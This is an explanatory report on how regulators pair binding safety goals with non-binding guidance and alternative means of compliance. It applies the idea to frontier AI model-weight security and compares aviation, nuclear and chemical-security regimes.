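# Non-prescriptive guidance for demonstrating compliance with frontier AI safety requirements

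## What is the difference between a safety requirement and guidance on how to meet it?

Regulators of dangerous technologies often put safety requirements and guidance in separate documents. A requirement is a legally binding statement of what a regulated firm must achieve or do. Guidance describes ways to meet the requirement and creates no new duties. A firm may follow the guidance, or use a different method and prove that it works equally well. Aviation and nuclear regulators work this way, and lawmakers are now deciding how far to do the same for the most capable AI systems.

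Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Frontier developers are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most proposals to regulate frontier AI aim to prevent severe harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or break into critical computer networks. Several developers have written documents, usually called safety frameworks, on how they assess and reduce such risks. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) listed what these frameworks typically contained at the time: the model capabilities that would call for extra safeguards, a commitment to test for those capabilities, a protocol for what the company does if it finds them, and a commitment to pause if it cannot put the safeguards in place. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised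 to adopt something similar.

### One requirement, written three ways

Suppose a legislature wants to stop criminals from stealing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. As Schuett and colleagues explain, a thief who has the weights can get around the developer's protections and use the model for a fraction of what it cost to train. This example is hypothetical, but real lawmakers face the same drafting choice.

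A regulator could write a prescriptive rule, which fixes the method: *the developer shall store all copies of the weights on servers in a locked building, encrypt them with 256-bit keys, obtain the approval of two employees before any copy leaves the servers, and keep access logs for two years.* An inspector can visit the building, check the key length, sample some approvals and read the logs without having to judge how criminals operate. But if a gang steals the weights through a supplier's software update, a developer that did these four things has still complied. A developer with a better design, such as chips that never release the weights in readable form, must still run the two-person approvals whether or not they add anything.

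The legislature could instead write a bare goal: *the developer shall prevent theft of model weights by criminal groups.* The firm then has to work out which groups might try, what they are capable of, and how much defence is enough. The inspector's job is harder, because there is no list to compare the firm against and a year without a known theft proves little. Perhaps nobody tried, or perhaps a thief copied the weights and the firm never noticed because the original was still in place. So the inspector must judge the defences directly, which takes skill close to that of the firm's own security staff. Two inspectors could disagree about the same defences, and the firm would find out which opinion counts only after paying for them.

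A goal with guidance keeps that second sentence as the law, word for word. The regulator then says in a separate document that it will accept a developer's security if the developer does the four things in the prescriptive rule, vets its software suppliers, and hires an outside team once a year to attempt a theft. For a developer that follows the document, the inspection looks much as it would under the prescriptive rule. The developer with the special chips may drop the two-person approvals, but it has to show that a criminal group would find its system at least as hard to steal from as one that follows the document. The inspector still has to exercise judgement in that case, but comparing a system with the published method is easier than deciding whether it is good enough with no benchmark, though still not easy. However, if the document omits a route that criminal groups actually use,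 every firm that follows it has the same weakness.

Much of what such a document would need already exists in draft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, defined five levels of security. A summary with the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct attack vectors and describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that level 1 holds off amateurs, level 3 cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 a state that has made the company a priority target. On that reading, "criminal groups" corresponds to roughly level 3. A four-item rule could miss many of the 38 attack vectors, though a single measure may block several. The levels are still a proposal by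 researchers, and would become guidance in the legal sense if a regulator adopted them.

The EU already pairs a safety requirement with guidance on how to meet it. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) ("the Code") describes ways to do so. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the right security measures under the Code depend on a stated "Security Goal" and include barriers to unauthorised network access, protection of unreleased model parameters and defences against insiders.

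Prescriptive rules and bare goals differ partly in who decides what firms must do, and when. Schuett and colleagues point out that policymakers settle the content of a specific rule when they draft it, whereas firms settle the content of a general principle when they act on it. Guidance is a compromise in which the regulator works out one good way to comply in advance but leaves firms free to use others. Decker (2018), in a research paper for the UK government, found that purely prescriptive and purely goal-based regulation are both rare, and that goals often come with non-binding guidelines or "safe harbours", legal rules that protect a firm from some liability or penalty if it followed a named practice.

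### The four parts of the structure

The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a study of high-hazard industries by the US scientific advisory body, defines a regulation as "a binding command, not a voluntary guideline", which is also the difference between a requirement and guidance. A *means of compliance* is the method and the evidence by which a firm shows that it meets a requirement. Both are needed, so a developer with excellent encryption but no record of who holds the keys has no means of compliance, even if its weights are secure. An *acceptable means of compliance* is one the regulator has said in advance that it will accept. Any other means the firm chooses is an *alternative means of compliance*, which the firm has to justify.

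The structure has four parts: a binding goal, published acceptable means of meeting it, a route by which a firm can propose an alternative, and a body that judges the proposal. Without a binding goal, the guidance is only advice. If there are no published means, firms and inspectors are left uncertain about what meets the goal. Without a route for alternatives, the developer with the special chips can't submit its argument and has to run the two-person approvals like everyone else, so the guidance becomes a prescriptive rule in practice. The judging body is probably the hardest part to supply. If its staff cannot follow the technical argument, they will tend either to approve whatever a confident firm sends them or to refuse everything unfamiliar.

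European aviation has all four parts. *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), states that the published means "cannot create additional obligations". But an organisation that departs from them loses the presumption that it complies, must demonstrate compliance itself, and needs the authority's approval before using the alternative.

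Those terms contain two choices that a frontier AI law would also have to make. One is who bears the burden of proof, which EASA's system places on the firm. The other is whether the regulator reviews an alternative before or after the firm adopts it. A regulator could let a developer adopt an alternative at once and defend it at the next inspection, which would be quicker and would suit a field where security methods change every few months. But nobody can recall stolen weights, so a mistaken alternative may do its damage before the inspection. This makes the case for prior approval stronger than it would be for a defect that a firm can repair.

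The law also has to set a standard for how good an alternative must be. The obvious standard is "at least as good as the published means". A recital in the European Commission's Code uses similar language and refers to "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" that a provider achieves more efficiently by other means. For weight security, applying this standard requires estimating how well each system would resist an attacker, and such estimates are rough.

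### Requirements that fix a method, a result or a way of managing

Instead of fixing a method or a result, a legislature can require the developer to plan and manage its own risk: *the developer shall identify the groups likely to try to steal its weights, assess how they could do so, adopt a written security plan, carry it out, and have it audited every year.* *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) analyses this approach using cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. Such a rule doesn't specify any security measures. The developer complies by doing the analysis and following its plan, so it can comply fully and still have its weights stolen.

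Management rules are less flexible than their reputation suggests. A firm may choose its own technology, but, as the National Academies point out, it may not substitute some other activity for the planning, so the rule does prescribe how the firm runs itself. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) notes that such rules are "sometimes mislabeled" as performance-based. Other labels are used inconsistently too. A *goal-based* requirement ordinarily fixes the result and leaves the method open, yet the National Academies' list of common labels puts "goal-based" next to "management-based", and Schuett and colleagues group both under "principle-based". It is safer to judge a rule by what it requires the firm to do than by what its supporters call it.

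The role of guidance differs in each case. Where the law fixes the method, guidance can do little beyond settling what the words cover, such as whether a locked cage in a shared data centre counts as a locked building. It cannot permit a method that the law rules out.

When the law requires a result, the role of guidance depends largely on whether that result can be measured. The National Academies give the example of a limit on sulphur dioxide emissions. Guidance for such a limit can cover instruments and sampling, and the measurements then show whether the limit has been met. No instrument can measure compliance with a requirement such as "prevent theft by criminal groups", so guidance has to supply most of the practical detail, including which attackers to plan for and what tests would count as evidence.

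Under a duty to plan and manage, guidance describes what a competent plan looks like, such as which risks the analysis should cover or how the company should set the thresholds at which it adds safeguards. A law that requires developers to adopt and follow a safety framework imposes this kind of duty. Its weakness is that a developer can produce a long, well-written plan without changing its practices, and only an inspector who understands the subject will notice. The National Academies therefore advise regulators to consider their own ability to audit and inspect before choosing rules of this type, and observe that in practice regulators tend to combine them with rules aimed at specific sources of risk.

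The line between method and result is less firm than the wording of a requirement suggests. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, quotes a US court's observation that a standard requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is formally about a result, but differs little from one requiring the vehicle to have lights. A requirement to protect model weights could work the same way. "The developer shall ensure that a thief cannot read the files" is worded as a goal, but for most developers it amounts to an order to encrypt the files.

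### Detailed guidance and voluntary codes

Guidance can be detailed without being prescriptive. A company that signs the European Commission's Code gives the EU's AI Office access to its unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and reassesses the framework at least every twelve months. The framework must include risk tiers, a justification for them, and an estimate of when the company will have a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far. Many statutes are less specific. The Code is still non-prescriptive because a company may meet its legal duties in another way. By contrast, "The developer shall encrypt the weights" is only six words long but is prescriptive because it rules out every other method.

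Other methods must be available in practice. If justifying an alternative takes two years and a large legal budget, nearly every firm will follow the guidance, and for those firms it will differ from a prescriptive rule mostly in theory.

Non-binding guidance can also be confused with a voluntary regime. The Seoul promises of 2024 were entirely voluntary, so a company that dropped its safety framework would have broken its word but not violated a safety requirement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accurately calls the Code "a voluntary tool", but the law behind it is binding. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may demonstrate compliance through other appropriate methods, while the AI Act's rules have applied to every new general-purpose model since 2 August 2025. Refusing to sign the Code therefore doesn't change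 a company's legal obligations, and the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

A regulator can also turn guidance into a requirement by making it a condition of a licence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes regulatory guides on how to meet its rules. NRC's *Health Physics Questions and Answers* confirms that these guides are not regulations and that other methods may be acceptable. However, the NRC commonly makes guides a condition of particular licences for companies that hold radioactive materials. Those companies must follow the guides named in their licences, while other licensees may treat the same guides as advice.

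## How does aviation separate rules from acceptable means of compliance?

EU aviation law has three levels. The European Parliament and the Council adopt the Basic Regulation, the European Commission adopts implementing rules under it, and EASA adopts technical documents below those. The first two levels are binding law. EASA's documents differ in their legal effect. The Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) are unusual because firms don't have to follow them, but inspectors must accept that a firm that does follow them has complied with the corresponding rule.

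| Document | Who adopts it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Regulation | European Parliament and Council | Firms and authorities |
| Implementing rules | European Commission | Firms and authorities |
| Certification specifications | EASA | Nobody in general, but an applicant must meet those that EASA designates for its product |
| AMC | EASA | Authorities, which must accept a firm that follows them, but not firms |
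| Guidance Material | EASA | Nobody |

### From the Basic Regulation to Guidance Material

The Basic Regulation contains general safety goals and the duty to obtain approval. Its Article 11, reproduced in EASA's *SECTION I* (2018), requires a type certificate for the design of an aircraft. This certificate approves the design rather than each aircraft built to it. Annexes to the Regulation list broad "essential requirements" for airworthiness. The implementing rules are more concrete and cover matters such as how a manufacturer applies for a certificate, how pilots qualify and how an airline runs its operations.

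Certification specifications turn the essential requirements into technical standards for a class of product. According to EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications*, firms and authorities may use them to show that a product meets the essential requirements, and they must be detailed enough for applicants to know the conditions for getting a certificate. CS-25 contains the specifications for large aeroplanes. In EASA's *Easy Access Rules Large Aeroplanes CS 25*, the acceptable means of compliance (AMC) come directly after the specification they belong to, so an engineer can read what the design must achieve and then a way to show that it does.

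Guidance Material explains what the other documents mean. For example, EASA may impose extra standards on a design with "novel or unusual" features, and the Guidance Material clarifies that these are features the existing standards for that product do not sufficiently cover. This helps an applicant predict what EASA will do, but the rule that protects firms who follow AMC does not mention Guidance Material.

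EASA's executive director approves all three kinds of document, so none of them needs a vote in Parliament. But the Basic Regulation (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) requires EASA to draw on the expertise of national aviation authorities when writing them, bring in outside experts or standards bodies whenever necessary, publish its drafts, consult widely and respond to the consultation in writing.

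### What AMC commit the authority to

Under the EU's rules for aircrew, set out in EASA's *ARA.GEN.115 Oversight documentation*, a pilot school that complies with the AMC has met the related requirements. EASA explains that the authority must recognise this without asking the school for further proof. For example, an inspector who thinks the published method of keeping training records is too weak can't demand a stronger one from a school that follows it. Authorities can respond to an urgent safety problem, but otherwise the way to fix a weak AMC is for EASA to amend it.

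The arrangement also keeps national authorities' practices from diverging. An authority may publish its own methods, but these count as alternative means of compliance. It cannot require a firm to use them instead of the AMC, and they commit only the authority that issued or approved them, so authorities in other countries need not accept them.

### How a firm gets an alternative approved

A firm that wants to use its own method first has to work out whether it counts as an alternative means of compliance. The legal definition covers both a substitute for an existing AMC and a new method where EASA has published none. EASA's additional criteria set a fairly low threshold. A method counts if it is technically different in character from the AMC or if it adds or deletes a field in one of the AMC's forms. Editorial changes don't count, and renumbering an operations manual normally doesn't either,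 unless whole chapters move (for example, chapter 7 becomes chapter 8). Where no AMC exists, a firm's internal procedure for carrying out a rule is usually not an alternative means, although EASA warns that firms and authorities may have to judge individual cases.

The firm then sends the authority a full description of the method, including any changes to its manuals, and an assessment showing that the method meets the implementing rules. UK CAA's *ORO.GEN.120 Means of compliance*, the version of the EU rule for aircraft operators that the UK kept after Brexit, requires an operator that needs a certificate to get approval before using the method. An operator that only has to declare its activity instead notifies the authority by sending a list of the alternatives it uses.

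The general procedure requires only that the method satisfy the rule. Proving that the method is at least as good as the AMC could be harder if the AMC go beyond the legal minimum.

The national aviation authority usually judges whether a method complies, but EASA does so for the organisations it oversees directly. The authority analyses the documents and inspects the firm if it considers this necessary. If the method complies, the authority must tell the applicant without undue delay, amend the firm's certificate where needed, send EASA the method's content with copies of the relevant documents, and inform the other member states.

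An approval covers only the firm that applied for it. A competitor using the same method must submit its own application, and an authority in another country has to evaluate the method again. This makes the route expensive for the industry, since many firms may have to prove the same point. The notifications partly offset this, because EASA uses them in its rulemaking and may propose some alternatives as new AMC. Any firm can then rely on those without a separate application.

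There seem to be no published figures on how often firms use alternative means of compliance. EASA publishes a list of the alternatives that national authorities have notified to it, but gives no total and warns that the list may be incomplete. Even a complete list would leave out the most useful numbers. Authorities notify only the methods they accept, so the list can't show how often they refuse one, or how many firms had a better method but decided that the paperwork wasn't worth it.

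### Advisory circulars in the United States

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues binding regulations and publishes advisory circulars on how to comply with them. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular on the safety of aircraft systems, describes "acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. It has no force of law, and the FAA will consider other methods that an applicant presents. Words such as "must" in the circular apply only to applicants who have chosen its method.

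The FAA's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) is optional, but a firm that uses it must follow it "in all applicable respects". This is sensible because the steps of a method often depend on one another. For instance, a firm that skips the independent review of its tests may no longer have a good reason to trust the results.

An American firm gets somewhat less protection from following the guidance than a European one. If the FAA learns of circumstances where following the systems circular would not result in compliance, it may require additional evidence from the applicant. The EU's aircrew rules contain no such reservation. The FAA can therefore correct for a flaw in its guidance while a project is under way, but the applicant is less certain that following the guidance will be enough.

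The FAA also publishes material that sits below the circulars' recommended methods. It issued *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) on the same day as its software circular, but expressly does not intend it as guidance. The document offers complementary information to firms that already use the recognised standard.

A regulator can in principle revise guidance quickly because guidance is not law, but the FAA has not always done so. The 2024 systems circular replaced one from June 1988, and a working group had recommended changes in 2010. The delay may be partly because the FAA issued the new circular together with changes to the regulations, which tied the guidance to the slower process of rulemaking.

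### Agreeing the methods before the work starts

Designing an airliner takes years, so a manufacturer needs to know well before the end whether the regulator will accept its tests. Both regulators therefore settle early which requirements apply to the product and how the manufacturer will show compliance.

The *certification basis* is the list of requirements for one product. In the EU, EASA draws it up and notifies the applicant. It normally consists of the certification specifications in force on the date of the application, so later changes don't disrupt the project. The applicant may choose to meet a newer specification, but must then also meet any others directly related to it. This prevents manufacturers from adopting only the lenient parts of an update.

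EASA can also adjust the list to the design. If a product cannot literally comply with a specification, EASA may accept something else that gives an equivalent level of safety. EASA writes *special conditions* for a product when the existing specifications are inadequate because the product has novel features or an unconventional use, or because experience with similar products has revealed a danger. The applicant must then comply with the whole certification basis. A certification specification is therefore non-binding at first but becomes compulsory for a manufacturer once it is part of that basis, much as a US nuclear guide does once it is a condition of a licence.

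Applicants put the methods in a *certification plan*, which the EU calls a certification programme. The FAA advises them to get early agreement on their chosen means of compliance. For a design with many complex or interconnected systems, the plan should cover how the systems depend on one another, the detailed means of compliance, and how the applicant will check that it has followed the plan throughout the project.

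European applicants also propose how closely the regulator should check each part of the work. EASA then decides based on how likely it is that a breach would go unnoticed and how much harm it could do. A new kind of flight control from an inexperienced company would get close attention, while a familiar component from a company with a good record might get little. EASA may still review any of the data, and the applicant must report problems that might call for closer checks.

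When no published document answers a technical question, the FAA and the applicant in the US can work it out in an *issue paper*, a document for a particular project. The FAA treats issue papers, alongside published circulars, as a possible source of guidance on specific software techniques. European applicants have a similar document called a certification review item. Issue papers let the regulator address a new technique before it has enough experience to write general guidance.

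*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI models before release, borrows both the certification basis and the certification plan from the FAA.

### How "extremely improbable" became one in a billion

US regulation 25.1309, which applies to the systems of large aeroplanes, requires that any catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The regulation doesn't prescribe how many computers or hydraulic pumps the aeroplane must have. EASA's CS-25 also has a specification numbered 25.1309.

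The intent of the goal is clear, but it is hard to apply. An engineer with a proposed design needs to know how improbable a failure must be and how to show that the design meets that standard. The FAA's circular gives a definition in words and a number for each level of severity.

| Effect of the failure | How rare it must be | Meaning in words | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
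| Major: a significant reduction in safety margins, possibly some injuries | Remote | Not expected on each aeroplane, but may happen several times across a number of them | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the crew | Extremely remote | May happen a few times in the life of all aeroplanes of the type | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths | Extremely improbable | Not expected in the life of all aeroplanes of the type | About 1 in a billion or less |

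The one-in-a-billion figure comes from accident statistics and some rough assumptions. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* recounts that the world had about four accidents per million flight hours in the 1970s. If a tenth of these involved aircraft systems, systems accounted for four accidents per 10 million hours. To improve on that, regulators chose a target of less than one per 10 million. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and divided the target by 100 to get one in a billion per hour for each condition.

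A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 60,000 hours accumulates 60 million hours. At one in a billion per hour, a single failure condition would cause an expected 0.06 accidents over that time, which fits the description "not expected in the life of all aeroplanes of the type". But 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would cause an expected six. One in a billion is therefore a reasonable target for one condition, but whether the whole aeroplane is safe enough depends partly on how many conditions there are. The assumption of 100 may suit some designs better than others.

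The number also has limited legal weight. It appears in the guidance, and the FAA says that meeting it provides some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough. A calculation alone is generally insufficient because the inputs are uncertain. However, the FAA may accept a result within a factor of three of the limit.

To do the calculation, a manufacturer identifies the ways in which its systems could fail, classifies the effects, and works out how likely each failure is. Suppose the aeroplane has two flight computers, and each breaks down once in 100,000 hours. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a one in 10 billion chance that both break down in the same hour, which is well within the limit. But the multiplication is valid only if the breakdowns are independent. If both computers share a power supply, one fault could disable both. The FAA therefore treats failures as a single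 failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and it almost never accepts that a single failure is extremely improbable.

The circular also gives numbers for duties that would otherwise be vague. For example, the regulation requires the manufacturer to eliminate, as far as is practical, hidden faults that would become dangerous in combination with another failure, such as a broken backup that nobody notices. The manufacturer must also limit how long any remaining ones can last. As an acceptable means of compliance, the FAA suggests that the failure rate multiplied by the time the fault can stay hidden should not exceed one in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need a check at least every 100 hours.

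The FAA exempts certain evacuation equipment from this part of the regulation because too many things can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate a meaningful probability. Instead, it requires particular design features or specific reliability tests. Even in a field with decades of accident data, the regulator uses a more prescriptive rule when it cannot define what an applicant would have to demonstrate.

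Pilots are another difficulty, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. If a design depends on the pilots noticing a fault and reacting, the manufacturer should verify that the warning appears, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond in time. The analysis may then assume that they do. The 2024 circular puts more emphasis on documenting pilot response times, as Congress instructed in a 2020 law that followed two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

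### Why software gets process evidence

Software can cause a catastrophic failure just as a hydraulic leak can, but it doesn't wear out. Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate from the history of similar pumps. A software error is a mistake in the requirements, design or code, and is present in every copy from the first day. It has no effect until the aeroplane meets the conditions that trigger it, and then every copy will normally fail in the same way.

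This invalidates the calculation for the two computers. If both run the same program, a single programming error can disable them at the same moment. Two different programs would help, but the teams that wrote them may have worked from the same mistaken requirement.

Testing can't supply the missing number either. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and even 1,000 computers running in parallel would need 114 years. The tests would also have to reproduce the conditions of real flights, including unusual ones, and changing the program would cast doubt on whether the earlier hours were still relevant. The FAA says that engineers can test the whole range of behaviour of a simple system. For a complex system, it says, this may be impossible because nobody can determine all the possible states, or impractical because there are too many tests to run.

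Regulators therefore accept *development assurance*, which means planned and systematic work to find and correct errors during development. The evidence about this process covers whether the requirements were complete, whether the design matches them, and whether the company tested what it built. The process must be stricter when a malfunction could do more harm.

Two industry bodies, rather than the FAA, wrote the detailed standard for airborne software. RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe published equivalent versions as DO-178C and ED-12C. The FAA recognises the standard in its 2017 software circular as an acceptable means of compliance. The standard sets objectives for each stage of the software's life and describes activities that would achieve them and the evidence that shows they have been achieved. Each program is assigned a level from D up to A, based on an analysis of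 the aeroplane's systems, with A for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure. The developer must satisfy all the objectives for that level, submit certain records to the regulator, and make others available on request.

For a flight-control program, the chain runs from the goal in regulation 25.1309 to the FAA's systems circular, then to the software circular, and finally to DO-178C, but only the regulation is binding.

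The guidance also lets a company with processes built around the previous edition of the standard, DO-178B, keep using them for new software under certain conditions. For example, the processes must have no known deficiencies that left an objective unmet, and the company must already have used them for a certified product at the same or a higher level. An experienced developer therefore doesn't have to rebuild a working process whenever a new edition appears, but an old standard can stay in use for a long time.

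A weakness of process evidence is that a company can follow a good process and still make a mistake. The FAA asks for an "adequate level of confidence" that developers have found and corrected errors, and doesn't claim that DO-178C turns this confidence into a probability. A level A program has met stricter objectives than a level D program, but nobody can calculate from this how much less often it will fail.

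This also makes it harder to propose an alternative to the standard. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) sets stricter conditions for software alternatives than the general procedure for pilot schools and airlines. An alternative must meet the relevant requirements and ensure a level of software safety equivalent to that of the AMC, and EASA must approve it separately for each product. Because there is no agreed measure of software safety, an applicant would have to argue that its process evidence is as convincing as the evidence produced by following the standard. Most companies will find it easier to follow DO-178C.

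## How do nuclear, chemical-security and medical-device regulators do it?

US regulators of nuclear plants, chemical sites and medical devices have all published non-binding guidance, but the benefit of following it differs by field. A nuclear applicant that uses a published method doesn't have to prove that the method is good enough. Most chemical sites had no such assurance. A device manufacturer often benefits more from following a technical standard that the regulator has recognised than from following the regulator's own guidance.

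### US nuclear regulatory guides

The NRC's regulatory guides fall into ten divisions, including power reactors, transport and occupational health, and each guide covers one narrow topic. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Guides* (2022), a directive for its staff, guides should generally use "should" to describe a method and may use "shall" or "must" only to quote or cite a requirement. Guides carry a standard disclaimer that they are "not substitutes for regulations, and compliance with them is not required", as in the NRC's *Evaluating Deviations and Reporting Defects and Noncompliance Under 10 CFR Part 21* (2018).

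An applicant that uses a guide's method doesn't have to show that the method satisfies the regulations. *On the Same (Nuclear) Pages* (Lochbaum, 2016), a commentary for the advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, uses tornadoes as an example. One guide gives design wind speeds of 230 miles per hour for the central United States and 160 for the west. An applicant that adopts the figure for its region still has to show that its buildings would survive such a wind, but it doesn't have to defend the figure.

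The NRC will accept a different method if it provides a basis for the findings that the Commission must make to issue or continue a licence. For an operating licence, the Commission must find, among other things, reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering the public. If an applicant in a central state wanted to design for winds of 200 miles per hour, it would need something like detailed local wind records, and the NRC would have to conclude from them that the plant would still be safe.

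This test compares the method with the law rather than with the guidance, as the EU's general procedure for aviation does. Lochbaum describes a stricter test, in which owners must convince the NRC that their method is comparable to the published one or better. Reviewers may well use the guide as their benchmark anyway, since they know its method best.

Guides also explain the reasons for the staff's positions where appropriate. Lochbaum gives an example of why this matters from a company where he consulted. A procedure prohibited workers from applying a certain epoxy to equipment inside the reactor's containment building, so they unbolted a component, coated it outside and put it back. The company had banned the epoxy because it could react dangerously with fluid released in an accident. Someone noticed the mistake before the reactor restarted. The workers would probably not have made it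 if they had known why the epoxy was banned.

The NRC often endorses an industry document instead of writing a method itself. It did this for its Part 21 regulations, which require companies to report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. The regulations date from 1977, and for about 40 years the NRC explained them through workshops, published answers and other notices, but these did not reduce the number of violations that inspectors found. In 2018 it issued a regulatory guide that endorses a document by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. In the core of the guide, which is barely a paragraph long, the NRC accepts the document as an adequate basis for compliance and clarifies who counts as the supplier when a plant uses a certified design.

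An endorsement doesn't cover everything the industry document cites. If the NRC has incorporated a cited standard into its regulations, companies must follow it. If the NRC has endorsed the standard in another guide, it is an acceptable method for the purposes described in that guide. Otherwise, a company that relies on the standard must justify doing so. Without this limit, the NRC could inadvertently approve a long chain of documents that its staff had never reviewed.

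If technical questions remain about a method, the NRC can issue a trial-use guide and let companies test the method in pilot applications. The staff then use the results to write an ordinary guide. A trial-use guide protects companies less than an ordinary guide, because its method is not approved for compliance unless the NRC writes it into a particular company's licensing basis.

### When a nuclear guide becomes binding

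A plant's *licensing basis* is, roughly, the set of requirements and commitments on which its licence is based. A guide becomes binding on a plant when it enters this set, for example because the owner commits to following it to comply with a regulation. Until then, inspectors may discuss the guide with the owner as one acceptable way to comply, but they may not call a departure from it a violation. Lochbaum explains that an industry standard endorsed by the NRC can become binding in the same way.

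A revised guide doesn't automatically replace the version in an existing licensing basis. When the NRC imposes a new or changed position on a plant it has already approved, it calls this *backfitting*. It must normally show that the change would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost, with exceptions such as changes needed for adequate protection of the public. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide Review, Development, Revision, and Withdrawal Process* (2013) explains that publishing a revised guide is not backfitting in itself, because existing licensees don't have to use it.

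However, if an owner later asks to change a part of its licensing basis that the guide covers, the staff can review the request against the guide's new version and may ask the owner either to follow it or to offer an equivalent alternative. An owner that thinks the staff are forcing a guide on it can appeal.

As with airborne software, old methods can stay in use for a long time. Under NRC guidance, current licensees can keep using a withdrawn guide, although nobody should use it for future licensing. In 2022 the NRC lengthened the usual interval for reviewing guides from five years to ten, though staff can review one sooner if the technology or the rules change.

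### Principles for inspectors in the United Kingdom

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) writes its central guidance for its own inspectors. British law requires nuclear operators to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and site licences require them to produce safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a plant is safe enough. Some researchers have proposed safety cases for AI models too. The nuclear operator decides how to make the argument, and inspectors assess it using ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles*, which cover topics such as engineering, radiation protection and accident analysis.

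The principles include numerical targets, usually in pairs. For a person outside the site, the targets for the annual risk of death from accidents there are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. ONR expects a new facility to meet at least the first. Once a facility meets the second, inspectors need not press for further improvements, but the operator still has a legal duty to make any that are reasonably practicable. In the US, by contrast, an operator that uses a guide's method doesn't have to show that the method is acceptable.

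Operators can read the principles too, and a sensible operator will write its safety case with them in mind. But it still has to explain why its own plant is safe and why it rejected other options, which makes it harder to comply by copying an approved method without understanding it. This approach also demands more of inspectors, who have to judge an original argument each time, and leaves operators less certain of the outcome.

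### The chemical-security standards

In 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) authority over security at high-risk chemical sites. Terrorists might steal chemicals from such a site to make weapons, or attack it to release a toxic cloud. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk site, according to figures cited in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how several US industries enforce security rules.

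DHS issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2007. They contained 18 performance standards, such as securing the perimeter, deterring theft of dangerous chemicals and deterring sabotage by insiders. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), DHS placed each site in one of four risk tiers, with Tier 1 the highest. Sites in higher tiers generally had to perform better. Every site had to address every standard, but some standards required no measures at some sites. For example, a site with no computers or other cyber equipment didn't need measures against cyberattacks.

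CISA's *Risk-Based Performance Standards Guidance* (2009) describes measures a site might use for each standard and the performance DHS would generally expect in each tier. (CISA is the DHS agency that later ran the programme.) The measures were examples, not necessarily the department's "preferred solution". Using them did not guarantee approval, because DHS judged whether the measures in a site's plan worked together well enough for that site.

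Congress also restricted the grounds on which DHS could reject a plan. Under the U.S. Code's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program* (2021), the department could not disapprove a plan because of "the presence or absence of a particular security measure", but had to disapprove any plan that failed the performance standards. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building on an open campus. DHS could not reject its plan for lacking a perimeter fence, but could reject it if strangers could walk into the building. The restriction legally protected a facility's freedom to choose its methods and forced reviewers to explain a refusal in terms of results.

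Companies still worried that inspectors would treat the guidance as a checklist. DHS's *Summary of Public Comments Received on the Draft Risk Based Performance Standards* replied that inspectors would "naturally" use it to inform their work, but not as a checklist. Six commenters thought that a target about stopping armed intruders implied a duty to hire armed guards. DHS disagreed, saying that a site could also meet the target by detecting intruders early and delaying them until the police arrived, or by installing controls that would quickly make the chemicals harmless.

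The draft guidance had also contained numbers, such as the percentage of vehicles to inspect. DHS removed all but the few already in the regulations, because readers might mistake the numbers for requirements. Other commenters, however, had wanted more precision, and asked, for instance, how "vigorous" differed from "extremely vigorous". Removing the numbers made the guidance less likely to become a de facto rule, but also less useful to a company trying to predict whether its plan would pass. The FAA, by contrast, kept its one-in-a-billion figure in non-binding guidance.

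### What chemical inspectors could enforce

DHS inspected a site before giving its plan final approval. According to *CFATS Monthly Statistics*, inspectors checked that the plan was accurate and that existing and planned measures were sufficient. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that inspectors returned periodically after approval to check whether the site was complying with its plan. A site that had promised a fence therefore had to build it, even though DHS could not have demanded one. The plan had much the same effect as a nuclear owner's commitment to a regulatory guide.

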